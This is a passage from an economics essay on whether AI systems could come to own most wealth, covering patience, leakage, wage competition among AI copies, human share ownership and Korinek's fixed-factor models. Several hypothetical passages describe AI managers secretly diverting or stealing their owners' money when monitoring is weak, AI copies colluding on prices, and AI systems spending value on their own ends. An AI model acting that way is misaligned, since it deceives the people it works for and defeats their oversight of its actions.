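Selection also applies to people, which limits the argument more than either side of that exchange acknowledged. Suppose AI systems and the owners of a tenth of human wealth spend 1 percent of their wealth a year, while everyone else spends 4 percent. Starting from 99 percent, the human share falls to about 91 percent and stays there, because the patient people's wealth grows as fast as the AI systems' wealth. Those people end up with nearly all human wealth, so inequality becomes severe even though dilution is mild. Patience drives the human share to zero only if AI systems are more patient than every substantial human owner, including foundations and state investment funds.

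Less patient owners can sometimes keep a share of the wealth. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy that new agents keep entering with no property, as newly made AI copies might. In some versions only the most patient agents own capital, while in others less patient agents own some too. Public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can produce the more even outcome. The model was not designed for AI, and applying it to a world where human labour earned almost nothing would require care.

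### Leakage from human-owned capital

AI systems could come to hold a larger share of wealth without investing better or saving more than people do, if some of the gains on human-owned capital end up owned by AI systems. The fraction of those gains that does so is called leakage. Some people who expect dilution argue that any leakage is enough to cause it, and that fast growth makes it happen quickly.

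The argument is that human owners can't capture everything AI systems earn with their capital, partly because they don't know how much that is. Suppose a woman rents out a server at the market price of 100 a day. One AI system can earn 105 a day with it and another can earn 150. To capture the whole gain, she would have to know both figures and charge each system accordingly, and even then a competing owner could offer the second system a lower price. So the AI systems keep 5 and 50, which they can invest. The problem is worst in new industries, where owners know least about what their capital can earn. In later years, the AI systems also earn returns on what they kept before, while human owners continue to lose part of what their capital earns.

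This argument is right about the direction, but the speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose all capital earns the same return, both sides reinvest everything, and a fraction L of the gains on human capital leaks. When total wealth grows at a rate g, human wealth grows at only (1 − L)g. By the time total wealth has grown G-fold, human wealth has grown by a factor of G^(1−L). Growth has therefore multiplied the human share by

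G^(1−L) / G = G^(−L).

The next table applies this formula to an economy in which people own everything at the start. The leakage rates are invented for illustration, and the results are simple arithmetic rather than estimates from a published study.

| Leakage L | Human share after tenfold growth | After thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth | Human wealth after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
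| 1% | 98% | 93% | 87% | 933 times the start |
| 10% | 79% | 50% | 25% | 501 times |
| 25% | 56% | 18% | 3% | 178 times |
| 50% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% | 32 times |

With a leak of L, the human share halves after 1/L doublings of the economy. At a leak of 1 percent, this takes a hundred doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^30. At 10 percent, it takes ten doublings. That would be about 42 years at the 18 percent annual growth of Korinek and Suh's baseline case, and about 234 years at 3 percent. Leakage reduces the human share more each year when the economy grows faster, which is not true of a difference in patience under logarithmic utility.

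A leak of 1 percent of *wealth* each year is much more serious than a leak of 1 percent of *gains*. It halves the human share in about 69 years, regardless of growth. It equals between 5 and 6 percent of gains in an economy growing at 18 percent, and a third of gains in one growing at 3 percent. Claims that "even 1 percent" would be ruinous usually depend on measuring the leak as a share of wealth.

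The leakage rate, L, includes only gains that go to AI systems that may keep them. The historical case for a high L is that established owners, such as landed aristocrats during industrialisation, missed much of the growth from new technology. Perhaps they captured less than half of it, though that is a guess. The newcomers who captured the rest were human, however, so this did not dilute human claims. If newcomers took half of all gains and AI systems owned a fifth of the newcomers' share, L would be 10 percent.

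Christiano considers a similar objection to his own model and rejects it. Losses that benefit nobody, such as the destruction of property, only reduce the growth rate. Other losses are windfalls for someone else, but he argues that in a world of machines the recipients are themselves a kind of capital that investors can buy. An investor who owns x percent of everything will therefore also own x percent of the recipients, and her share will hold steady.

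This reply works if people own the AI systems, but not if the systems own themselves, because investors could not then buy them. Christiano's model also assumes that owners can determine the values of their machines. An AI manager that secretly diverted its owner's money would violate that assumption without any change in the law. The strength of the leakage argument therefore depends on how AI systems acquire assets.

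The formula also assumes that none of the gains on AI-held capital return to people. If a fraction M did, for example through taxes or purchases from human-owned monopolies, the human share would settle at M/(L + M) instead of falling to zero. With L at 10 percent, the human share would settle at a third if M were 5 percent, and at a half if M were 10 percent.

### Competition among AI copies

Earnings from work could enlarge AI-held wealth much faster than any of these mechanisms. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) draws on older research into how saving affects ownership. It explains that in the economist Luigi Pasinetti's 1962 model, workers who save acquire capital and then receive part of the profits. AI workers who kept their wages could do the same.

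An economy like the one in the earlier example produces 100 a year, of which 60 pays for work and 40 goes to capital worth 400. If AI systems did all the work and saved the whole 60, their savings in the first year would equal 15 percent of all existing wealth. If that ratio persisted and human and AI capital otherwise grew at the same rate, AI systems would own half of all wealth in under five years.

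But AI workers have running costs, and competition could push their wages down to that level. If running costs took 57 of the 60, AI systems would save 3 a year and take about 92 years to reach half. If running costs took all 60, AI systems would never reach half by working.

The economist Robin Hanson has made the case for such competition since the 1990s. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he considered software copies of human brains, which he later called ems, short for emulations. Because ems could multiply quickly and cheaply, he expected their wages to fall while total wealth rose.

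He later gave the technology site Gizmodo a formula for the wage in each type of job, assuming that computers for ems can be made quickly in large numbers. The wage covers the cost of renting and running the hardware, a copy's share of the cost of training, and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training costs $1 million, each copy needs to earn back $100 when there are 10,000 trained copies, but $100,000 when there are ten. The higher pay in the smaller occupation only covers training, so it leaves no surplus to save.

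Rare talent commands a high wage in ordinary labour markets because nobody can copy the person who has it. In a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced on Econlib, Hanson argues that this premium would mostly vanish for ems (emulated human brains), since even the most skilled could be as plentiful as any other kind. This would happen only if enough ems were willing to copy themselves and they did not organise against competing with each other. The argument applies to other AI systems to the extent that they are also cheap to copy.

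People could avoid poverty even if AI systems earned low wages. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he agreed almost entirely with Hanson. He expected intelligent machines to vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people continued to consume far more. But people would have to live off their property, because their own wages would also fall.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, reaches a similar result in a model with a fixed factor, an input such as land whose supply cannot grow. In the outcome that is best for people, machines receive just enough to maintain themselves and people receive all the income from the fixed factor. These machines could be described as human property or, Korinek adds, equally as "emancipated but broke", because even legally free machines cannot save if they earn only their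 upkeep.

### Which AI systems could still save

An AI system could earn more than its running costs only if it had something scarce. Korinek (2018) lists an initial endowment, superior productivity and greater patience as ways for AI systems to gain resources in a market economy, in a second talk titled *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. A gift such as the bitcoin sent to Truth Terminal is an endowment, and competition for jobs does not take it away. Patience helps only a system that already has income to save.

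An AI system earns extra income from superior productivity only while rivals cannot match it. If anyone may copy the system, its copies compete with it and customers get the benefit. A system that kept a valuable method or dataset secret could charge more until others caught up. A group of copies could also charge more if they agreed not to undercut each other. Copies with identical goals might keep such an agreement more easily than human workers do, although customers could turn to a rival model.

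Extra income that depends on trust may be harder for competition to eliminate. Korinek mentions "machine agency rents" as a reason sufficiently intelligent machines might receive more than their upkeep. An agency rent is extra income that an agent gets because its employer cannot fully monitor it. Suppose an AI manager could steal 10 units from the owner, with a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing its job. Stealing would bring it 10 units plus, on average, half the value of keeping the job, so staying honest is worthwhile only if the job is worth at least 20 units more to the manager than its next best option. An owner might offer that much even with thousands of cheaper copies available, because a cheaper copy would have less to lose by stealing. Better monitoring would reduce the premium needed.

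The growth of an AI-held share could also depend on when AI systems begin to keep their earnings. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that if firms can make AI workers faster than they can build the equipment those workers need, equipment becomes scarce and wages fall. Growiec and colleagues expect the same bottleneck in the long run, but they allow for a period before hardware becomes the constraint in which the income share of AI services rises sharply. AI systems that could keep their earnings in that period might save a great deal. Even if their wages later fell to running costs, they would still own their capital, which would continue to earn the same return as everyone else's.

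## Whether human ownership of AI firms keeps the gains in human hands

As long as the law treats AI systems as property, their earnings belong to their owners, just as a taxi's fares belong to the taxi company. AI systems would then accumulate no wealth of their own, and humans would still hold all wealth and receive all income, however rich AI firms became.

### The case for relying on ownership

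Shareholders gain from the profits an AI company retains as well as from those it pays out. If the company earns 100, pays 20 in dividends and spends 80 on data centres, its shareholders receive only 20 in cash, but they own a company with 80 more in assets and can sell their shares for correspondingly more. If other companies hold the shares, the gain passes to those companies' shareholders. The chain of ownership may run through pension funds or governments, but it nearly always ends with people, even if no person works at the AI company.

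In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues against a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose economic influence as AI takes over their work. Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but he sees no reason for the human share of income to fall, because the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. They would not need to understand the new economy, since AI systems could invest for them.

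Davidson also argues that if AI systems do receive wages, competition among copies could push those wages down to running costs, and that if it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Such a tax would limit dilution but not prevent it. Suppose people and AI systems earned equal returns and saved everything, including the tax revenue, and AI wages stayed in proportion to total wealth. The human share of wealth would then settle at the tax rate, for example at 60 percent under a 60 percent tax.

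Others who doubt that all of humanity would lose out expect AI-run organisations to gain the legal status of companies while people keep owning the surplus throughout the transition. They think no powerful society would give highly productive AI systems strong property rights until it was fairly confident that the systems shared human values. A weak country might, but most AI systems would still belong to people elsewhere who wanted to keep owning them.

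A weak country might become strong. Trammell warns that when growth comes from capital alone, the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. But people would have little reason to invest in companies whose profits went to AI systems.

Davidson likewise sees no competitive pressure towards AI ownership. A person can let an AI system make as much money as possible, without any oversight, and still own the proceeds. Even the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who expects human ownership to fail, concedes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent agents when obedient ones are available. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from owners gradually allowing more autonomy.

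In making the best case he can against his own view, Davidson imagines AI systems that do not seek power but do not quite share their owners' goals either. People who deploy them freely get ahead of people who don't, and come to believe that there is nothing wrong with an AI system spending resources on itself. Eventually an owner can stay competitive only by using systems that divert more than 99 percent of the value to their own ends, even though she still holds title to everything. Davidson finds the story coherent but unlikely, partly because millions of capable AI systems could work on the alignment problem while it unfolded.

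Kulveit replied that people cannot easily invest in an economy that is changing radically, and that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson answered that everyone already depends on the state. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings to theft can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Human ownership would have to work much more reliably than it does now, because nobody could fall back on wages.

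### How shares could change hands

If AI systems gained the right to own property, they could acquire shares in human-owned firms without seizure or fraud, for example as pay. Many technology companies pay their staff partly in new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders.

When Anthropic floated on the stock market in November 2026, the offer price valued it at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A fully diluted count adds shares the company may have to issue later, such as those promised to employees. If Anthropic issued all of them, the holders of existing shares would own about 73 percent of the company instead of all of it.

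This figure is an upper limit on what staff pay could explain, since a fully diluted count can also include shares promised to investors. It reflects promises made over several years, so it is not an annual rate. It also does not mean that existing holders lose 27 percent of their wealth, because the work employees gave in exchange helped make the company valuable.

AI workers might keep much less than this. If their pay only covered their running costs, they would have to sell their shares to buy computing power. If they kept new shares equal to 1 percent of every company each year, the human share would halve in about 69 years, as it would with the annual leak of 1 percent of wealth considered earlier.

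People could also sell shares to AI systems. When a company reinvests all its profits, an owner who lives on her investments has to sell some shares every year. Suppose people sell 4 percent of their shares each year. If AI systems buy a tenth of these and other people buy the rest, the human share takes about 173 years to halve. If AI systems buy them all, it takes about 17 years. Companies could avoid such sales by paying dividends, or by buying back their own shares, which gives sellers cash and leaves the remaining shares with people. AI systems would also need money before they could buy anything, so sales could only speed up dilution that had already begun.

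Some ownership chains end without a human owner. Trammell expects foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must typically spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but one that earned 20 percent would still grow by about 15 percent. In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as future owners of capital. If a foundation's trustees left every decision to AI managers, AI systems would control capital that a charity owned, much as they would in the non-profit that Truth Terminal's creator wants for the bot.

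### The limits of index investing

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so its investors do not have to guess which will succeed. If people owned the same fraction of every firm in the economy, including each new one, the rise of new industries could not dilute their claims.

Millidge argues that nobody can invest this broadly. In a technological revolution, most growth happens in a few sectors and goes to new firms, while index funds mostly hold established ones. No fund holds even every technology startup in Silicon Valley. Some startup investors come close, but outsiders have trouble investing through them, and savers who reach them through a pension fund pay a series of middlemen. The best new firms may not need savers' money. Many early industrialists bought one factory or mine with a small loan and reinvested the profits. Successful websites later grew in much the same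 way, and their founders kept most of the gains because they had sold little of the business.

Anthropic's stock market listing supports part of this. The public could not buy its shares directly until it was worth over a trillion dollars, and even then The Tech Portal expected it to take at least 15 trading days to become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, a widely tracked index. But Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion, together at least 18 percent of the existing shares, so anyone whose index fund held those two companies had owned a small piece of Anthropic all along. Index investors missed much, but not all, of the growth, and the gains they missed went mainly to other people.

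In the forum discussion of Davidson's essay, the commenter writing for Kulveit observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another participant replied that the same rules would restrict AI systems at least as much. The commenter for Kulveit suggested that AI systems already inside a successful company could copy themselves and build on their advantage, but the other participant saw no reason why people with the same access and AI assistance should be slower. Davidson concluded that such barriers would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, at the expense of both other people and AI systems.

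Whether new firms dilute human wealth depends mostly on who receives the founder's stake. Today, founders and early employees take a large part of a new firm's growth, which lets newcomers overtake people with old fortunes. Trammell expects this turnover to end once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down", because the founder's stake would go to whoever owned the AI entrepreneur.

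An AI entrepreneur that owned itself would keep the founder's stake. Suppose new firms produce 60 percent of all gains and their founders keep half of that. If independent AI systems found a tenth of these firms, they receive 3 percent of all gains, and by the leakage formula people still own 93 percent of all wealth after tenfold growth. If independent AI systems found all of the new firms, people own 50 percent. Millidge's point about indexing explains why outside investors miss part of the growth, but those missed gains dilute human ownership only if the legal status of AI systems changes or people lose control over them.

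### The landed aristocracy

Millidge supports his argument with the history of the European landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. They seemed well placed to profit from industrialisation, which needed enormous investment in factories, canals and railways. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor or irrelevant.

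His explanation is based on what landlords knew. A farm's yield was fairly predictable and every farmer needed land, so a landlord knew roughly how much a tenant could pay and charged nearly all of it. A factory could produce far more than a farm on the same plot, but only the industrialist knew how much more. Landlords also competed with one another, which kept the rent near the market price for land and left most of the extra value with the industrialist.

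Millidge gives no figures for the decline, but land's share of national wealth fell steeply. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty estimated that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of Britain's national capital in the early eighteenth century and makes up less than 2 percent today. A family that owned a constant fraction of British farmland throughout, and nothing else, would have kept only about 3 percent of its original share of national wealth.

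Landowning families could have sold fields and bought railway shares, so the fall in land's share does not show what happened to them. *The Dead Are Wealthier Than the Living*, Pacific Standard's summary of Piketty's book, says the Great Depression and the two world wars destroyed the landed and urban gentry who lived on inherited wealth. If so, a class of rich heirs survived more than a century of industrial growth, although the heirs of 1910 may not have descended from the landowners of 1750.

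Politics may also explain more of the decline than markets do. According to the introduction to his interview on Conversations with Tyler, Piketty later traced the rise in equality to movements against aristocratic and colonial societies that began in the late eighteenth century, rather than to deterministic economic forces. Millidge acknowledges that the aristocracy lost power violently in many countries, but says it did so peacefully in many others. The peaceful cases are better evidence for his mechanism, though even there governments could tax estates and change inheritance laws.

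A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocracy could own property. The steam engines did much of the new work but acquired no wealth, because they were property themselves. An AI system that founds companies has abilities like an industrialist's but the legal status of a steam engine. The history is therefore a good warning for people who own the wrong kind of capital, such as a house or shares in a declining industry, but it supports a forecast of dilution only if AI systems come to own assets.

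### Which people own the shares

Even if ownership kept all income in human hands, most people would receive little of it. Trammell gives the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023, from which the last column follows:

| Households, by wealth | Fraction of all household-owned public shares | Holding per household, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
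| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 15% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2% |

If all income came from shares and followed this distribution, a typical household in the poorest half would receive 2 percent of the average income. If that household now earns half the average, output would have to grow 25-fold to keep its income from falling.

The table leaves out private companies, whose ownership is even more unequal. Their share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time Trammell wrote. He attributes the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology, which are hard for small investors to value and lose value when a company describes them publicly.

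Some leading AI developers have since gone public. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did so in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic's offering was a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Other savers may come to own small stakes through the index funds in their 401(k) retirement accounts (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

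These offerings legally allow almost anyone to buy shares, but they distribute only a small part of the ownership. They also do nothing for households that have no savings to invest. Anthropic sold about 7 percent of its shares, and individual investors could have received at most 1.5 percent of the company. Those investors also got little say in how it is run, because its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

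People in poor countries have even less protection. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import modern equipment and employ underused workers more productively. Trammell expects full automation to remove this advantage. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital its people owned at the start. Some countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up, but these resources earn only about 5 percent of world income today, and foreigners own many of them.

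### *Capital in the 22nd Century* and its critics

In an essay published on 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel start from Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it. Extra tools add little without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose.

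Machines that can operate other machines would remove this limit. Capital would stay useful as it accumulated, and its share of income would approach 100 percent. Income would then become at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. American income scores 0.42 before redistribution, and American wealth scores 0.75. The highest income score on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

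Trammell and Patel expect income to become more unequal than wealth is now, because much of what the poor own plays no part in making computers or robots. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is property, typically a home, and much of an ordinary house's value comes from being close to other people and their jobs. The gap would widen further as the rich saved more and gained access to better investments. Trammell and Patel see a global, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

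The economist Paul Krugman argues in *The New Inequality* (2026) that concentrated ownership of capital is already replacing differences in education as the source of inequality. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that the tax base also erodes as income shifts from workers to owners.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 percent. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace workers perfectly at everything, or capital would have to grow faster than labour forever. Capital could sustain that growth only if its returns, however much of it had accumulated, still covered wear and obsolescence and rewarded savers for waiting.

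Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5 percent a year, so if machines lose 10 percent of their value each year, they must earn 13 to 15 percent. But rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. Trammell himself cites in his notes an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, lose 30 percent of their value each year. They would have to earn 33 to 35 percent indefinitely for accumulation to continue. If returns fell below that level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share of income at 60 or 80 percent, and workers would still receive the rest. Trammell and Patel could reply that factories able to reproduce themselves quickly might earn far more than 35 percent. The dispute then depends on whether land, energy or some other input eventually limits those factories.

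In his Stratechery article *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson questioned whether ownership would matter if AI could do every job. He argued that everyone could then have every material thing they wanted without owning a robot. Mowshowitz has the better argument, because people with no income can't buy food even when prices fall. Those without capital would depend on redistribution or charity, even if either would cost very little compared with total wealth.

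Thompson also expects people to keep paying for human work because a human does it. They would still want human podcasters, artists and lovers, and would compete for status with things a machine could not have made. Trammell replies that labour can lose its importance even if such jobs survive. This would happen if each kind of human work had a machine-made alternative that most customers accepted, so that they did not shift a growing share of their spending to the human version as machine-made goods became plentiful. Some people would certainly pay extra for human performers, but it is much less clear that they would spend enough to support billions of workers.

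Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that equally good AI advisers would keep inequality at its existing level rather than let it grow. But people would still save at different rates, and a person who started with nothing would stay poor either way.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume people will keep owning the capital. If AI systems could own it too, he expects them to end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to AI systems instructed to pursue them. Kulveit made the same prediction in a comment on the essay, relying on Millidge's argument. If people could hire equally good AI managers, better returns alone would not give AI systems all the capital, but greater patience or steady leakage could. Thompson's doubt is more basic, since he finds it implausible that such capable AI would remain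 under human control and 2025 property law. Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality among people therefore depends on continued human ownership of capital, which Davidson also relies on.

### Saving before the change

If ownership will decide who benefits, people have a reason to acquire capital while they can still earn wages. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled what happens when everyone acts on this. In his model, AI takes over all work at an unknown date. The pay for that work then goes to households according to how much capital each one owns on that date. Household i, with capital k_i, receives a share of AI labour equal to

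k_i^λ / (the sum of k^λ over all households),

where λ measures how strongly wealth counts. Take two households, one with three times the capital of the other. If λ is 0, each gets half of the AI labour. If λ is 1, the richer one gets 75 percent, and if λ is 2, it gets 90 percent.

Capital in this model earns a return and gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. Anyone who lends money instead of holding capital gives up that claim, so lenders demand higher interest. The one-year interest rate is about 3 percent when λ is 0. When λ is 1, it rises to 9.9 percent under the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when such AI will arrive, and to 16.3 percent under those on the prediction platform Metaculus.

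Households also save about 80 percent of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. He compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but because they all save equally, nobody gets ahead and everyone consumes less.

Households own all AI labour in the model, so the human share stays at 100 percent. The amount of AI labour is fixed, although real firms could build more. Most importantly for who benefits, Maresca assumes that all households start with the same wealth, although real households do not. Under his rule with λ at 1, a household that owned no capital when AI took over would receive no AI labour.

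## What a smaller share of a larger economy would buy

AI systems could own nearly everything while people lived better than they do today. Peter Salib, who with Simon Goldstein proposed private-law rights for AI systems, has conceded to a critic that these systems might come to own almost all property. He thinks people would still be immensely wealthy by present standards, because a small share of a vast economy can be worth more than all of a small one. If output grew a thousandfold while the human share of income fell from 100 percent to 1 percent, human income would rise tenfold.

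### The optimistic case

Salib and Goldstein expect much of the benefit of growth to reach people through trade, as trade with richer countries helped South Korea grow quickly. AI systems would sell people scientific discoveries, which people would use in their own economy. Salib adds that Koreans are poorer than Americans but very rich by any historical standard.

The comparison with Korea is imperfect because AI systems would buy land and electricity in the same markets as people, and they could be copied to compete with human workers. American buyers did not outbid Korean families for their homes and rice fields, and American firms could not manufacture extra workers.

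In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect most people to become vastly better off, even though full automation could push wages below subsistence. They point to investment income, which households without savings do not have. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

Growth in output would be a poor guide to what people received. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) subtracts the resources that AI agents absorb for their own purposes from the output available for human consumption and investment. If measured GDP rose from 100 to 1,000 and agents absorbed 950, only 50 would be left for people, half of the original total. The model also has a stable outcome, in which output grows fast enough to cover both the agents' needs and a large rise in human consumption.

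### Cheap goods and scarce land

Growth makes a good cheap when firms can make more of all its inputs. Robots could build more robots, power plants and factories, so manufactured goods might become almost free. But some inputs, such as land in a city centre, are fixed in supply. Buyers compete for them, so their prices rise with buyers' incomes, and people whose incomes rise more slowly end up with less of them.

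Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, compare economies with and without a fixed factor. If firms can multiply every input, the human wage may stay the same while labour's share of income falls to zero, so workers lose ground only in relative terms. If land or another natural resource limits production, real wages fall and the owners of that resource take all the rents. Scarce land can hurt workers even when production doesn't use it, because they need somewhere to live. The paper describes a city where rich owners take the best locations near the centre and workers move to the outskirts, where housing is cheaper and the commute is longer.

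A simple calculation shows how much land could matter. Suppose people and AI systems both spend a fraction β of their income on land, output measured in manufactured goods grows G-fold, and the human share of income falls from 1 to h. People can then buy hG times as many manufactured goods as before, but can afford only a fraction h of the land. A standard index of living standards, which weights each change by its share of spending, gives

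(hG)^(1−β) · h^β = h · G^(1−β).

People are better off only if this exceeds 1. The table shows how many times larger output must be to keep them as well off as before.

| Human share of income | No spending on land | 10% of spending | 30% of spending | 50% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 1% | 100 | 167 | 720 | 10,000 |

In a world like Salib's, with a human share of 1 percent and thousandfold growth, people's income would rise tenfold, but those who spent 30 percent of it on land would be only about 26 percent better off. If the human share fell according to the leakage formula, with a leak of L, people would gain from growth as long as L + β was less than 1.

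These results depend on AI systems spending the same share of their income on land as people do. If people spent 30 percent of their income on land and AI systems spent 3 percent, people with 1 percent of all income could still afford about 9 percent of the land. The index also assumes that enough manufactured goods can make up for any loss of space. That assumption fails if people can no longer buy food, though it is reasonable if they only have to move to a smaller flat.

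Markets have sometimes moved a basic resource away from local people who needed it because richer, distant customers outbid them. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith notes that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

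A rise in the price of land hurts people who rent it and helps people who own it. Suppose a field grows food worth $1,000 a year and an AI company would pay $20,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. A tenant farmer would lose the field, while an owner could rent it to the company and use the income to buy food, as long as someone still grows food elsewhere.

Even slow automation can hurt wages when something is in fixed supply. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh modelled gradual automation and found that wages kept rising. They then reran the model with a fixed factor, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of output. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour was no longer scarce, although people still had tasks that machines could not do. The fixed factor limited capital growth, so automation outpaced it.

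In a 2018 talk on people and intelligent machines, Korinek suggested that prices already fall faster for the things machines use than for the things people use. If so, the same sum would buy more computing power over time but not more housing. According to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, he estimated that the machine economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy had almost stagnated. His estimate treats companies such as Google and Facebook as early artificial agents. People own those companies, so the estimate is evidence that prices and growth differ between the two economies, but not that AI ownership has diluted human claims.

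### People and machines on the same land

Korinek's 2018 model combines wages, rents and competition for a fixed factor. Economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as objects that people use. He treats both as entities that absorb resources and supply labour. A person absorbs food and a machine absorbs electricity, and either population grows when its members receive more than they need to maintain and replace themselves. The simplest version has one good and one fixed factor:

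Y = T^a · (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−a).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Total output | To be calculated |
| T | Supply of the fixed factor, such as land or energy | 1 |
| a | Fraction of output that goes to owners of the fixed factor | 0.3 |
| Lh, Lm | Numbers of people and machines | To be calculated |
| Ah, Am | Labour supplied by one person and by one machine | 1 and 10 |
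| sh, sm | Subsistence needs: the output that one person or one machine must absorb for its population to stay level | 1 and 1 |

The results below are new calculations that apply Korinek's equations to invented values; he did not publish them. In this example, a machine does ten times as much work as a person and needs the same resources.

Without machines, the land supports a population of 1, which could stand for a million people or a billion. Each person needs 1 unit of output and gets 0.7 from wages and 0.3 from rent.

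Suppose people own all the land and add machines as long as each one produces more than the 1 unit of output it needs for subsistence. Let E be total labour, Ah·Lh + Am·Lm. One more machine adds (1 − a)·Am/E^a, or 7/E^0.3, to output, which falls to 1 when E reaches about 656. Output is then E^0.7, or about 94, and 30 percent of it, about 28, is rent. A person supplies a tenth as much labour as a machine, so the human wage is 0.1, a tenth of subsistence. Each person needs another 0.9 from rent, so the economy can support about 31 people (28/0.9) for every one it supported before.

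Machines make people collectively much richer but make their labour almost worthless. If the human population stayed at 1 instead of growing, people would have, on average, about 28 times what they needed. But a person without land would still earn only a tenth of what she needed, and if people owned no land, none could survive without transfers.

Korinek also considers outcomes in which people and machines share ownership of the land. The rent machines receive then covers part of their upkeep, so their numbers grow further and wages fall further.

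| Human share of land | People | Machines | Output | Human share of income | Human wage, with subsistence at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 31 | 62 | 94 | 33% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 24 | 124 | 149 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 195 | 201 | 3% | 0.07 |
| 0% | 0 | 215 | 215 | 0% | 0.07 |

The row for 10 percent illustrates Salib's optimistic case. People receive only 3 percent of income, yet their land supports 6.5 times the original population. They could support the original population with only about 1.5 percent of the land. Without trade with machines, a tenth of the land would support only a tenth of the original population. The gains from trade are therefore very large, but people receive them as landowners rather than as workers.

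In the bottom row, the 215 machines produce and use all the output, which answers the common objection that an economy needs human customers. Korinek calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand for goods.

When people own all the land and use machines, the human wage as a fraction of human needs equals

(Ah/sh) / (Am/sm).

People can live on wages alone only if they supply at least as much labour per unit of resources as machines do. More efficient chips reduce the resources a machine needs for upkeep, which pushes wages down further. A technology that makes the whole economy more productive leaves wages unchanged, because machines multiply until they again earn only their upkeep.

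Korinek and Suh get a more hopeful result from a model with no fixed factor, in which AI automates research. In this model, rapid technical progress makes wages grow without limit, even after automation has made labour no longer scarce. They expect that fixed factors will eventually constrain both production and research, but they did not build a model that combines the two effects.

### Korinek's proposition and its exceptions

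Korinek then allows for several goods and lets machine productivity keep growing. His proposition, which he calls the "Law of Iron Population", is that both human numbers and the output added by one more person fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- AI systems have no property rights, so people keep everything above the machines' upkeep.
- AI systems place no value on any of the fixed factors needed to make what people consume.
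- Human labour remains essential for making something that AI systems cannot do without.

The human population could fall without famine. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people might have fewer children because they could not afford the space and education they wanted for them.

#### If AI systems hold no property

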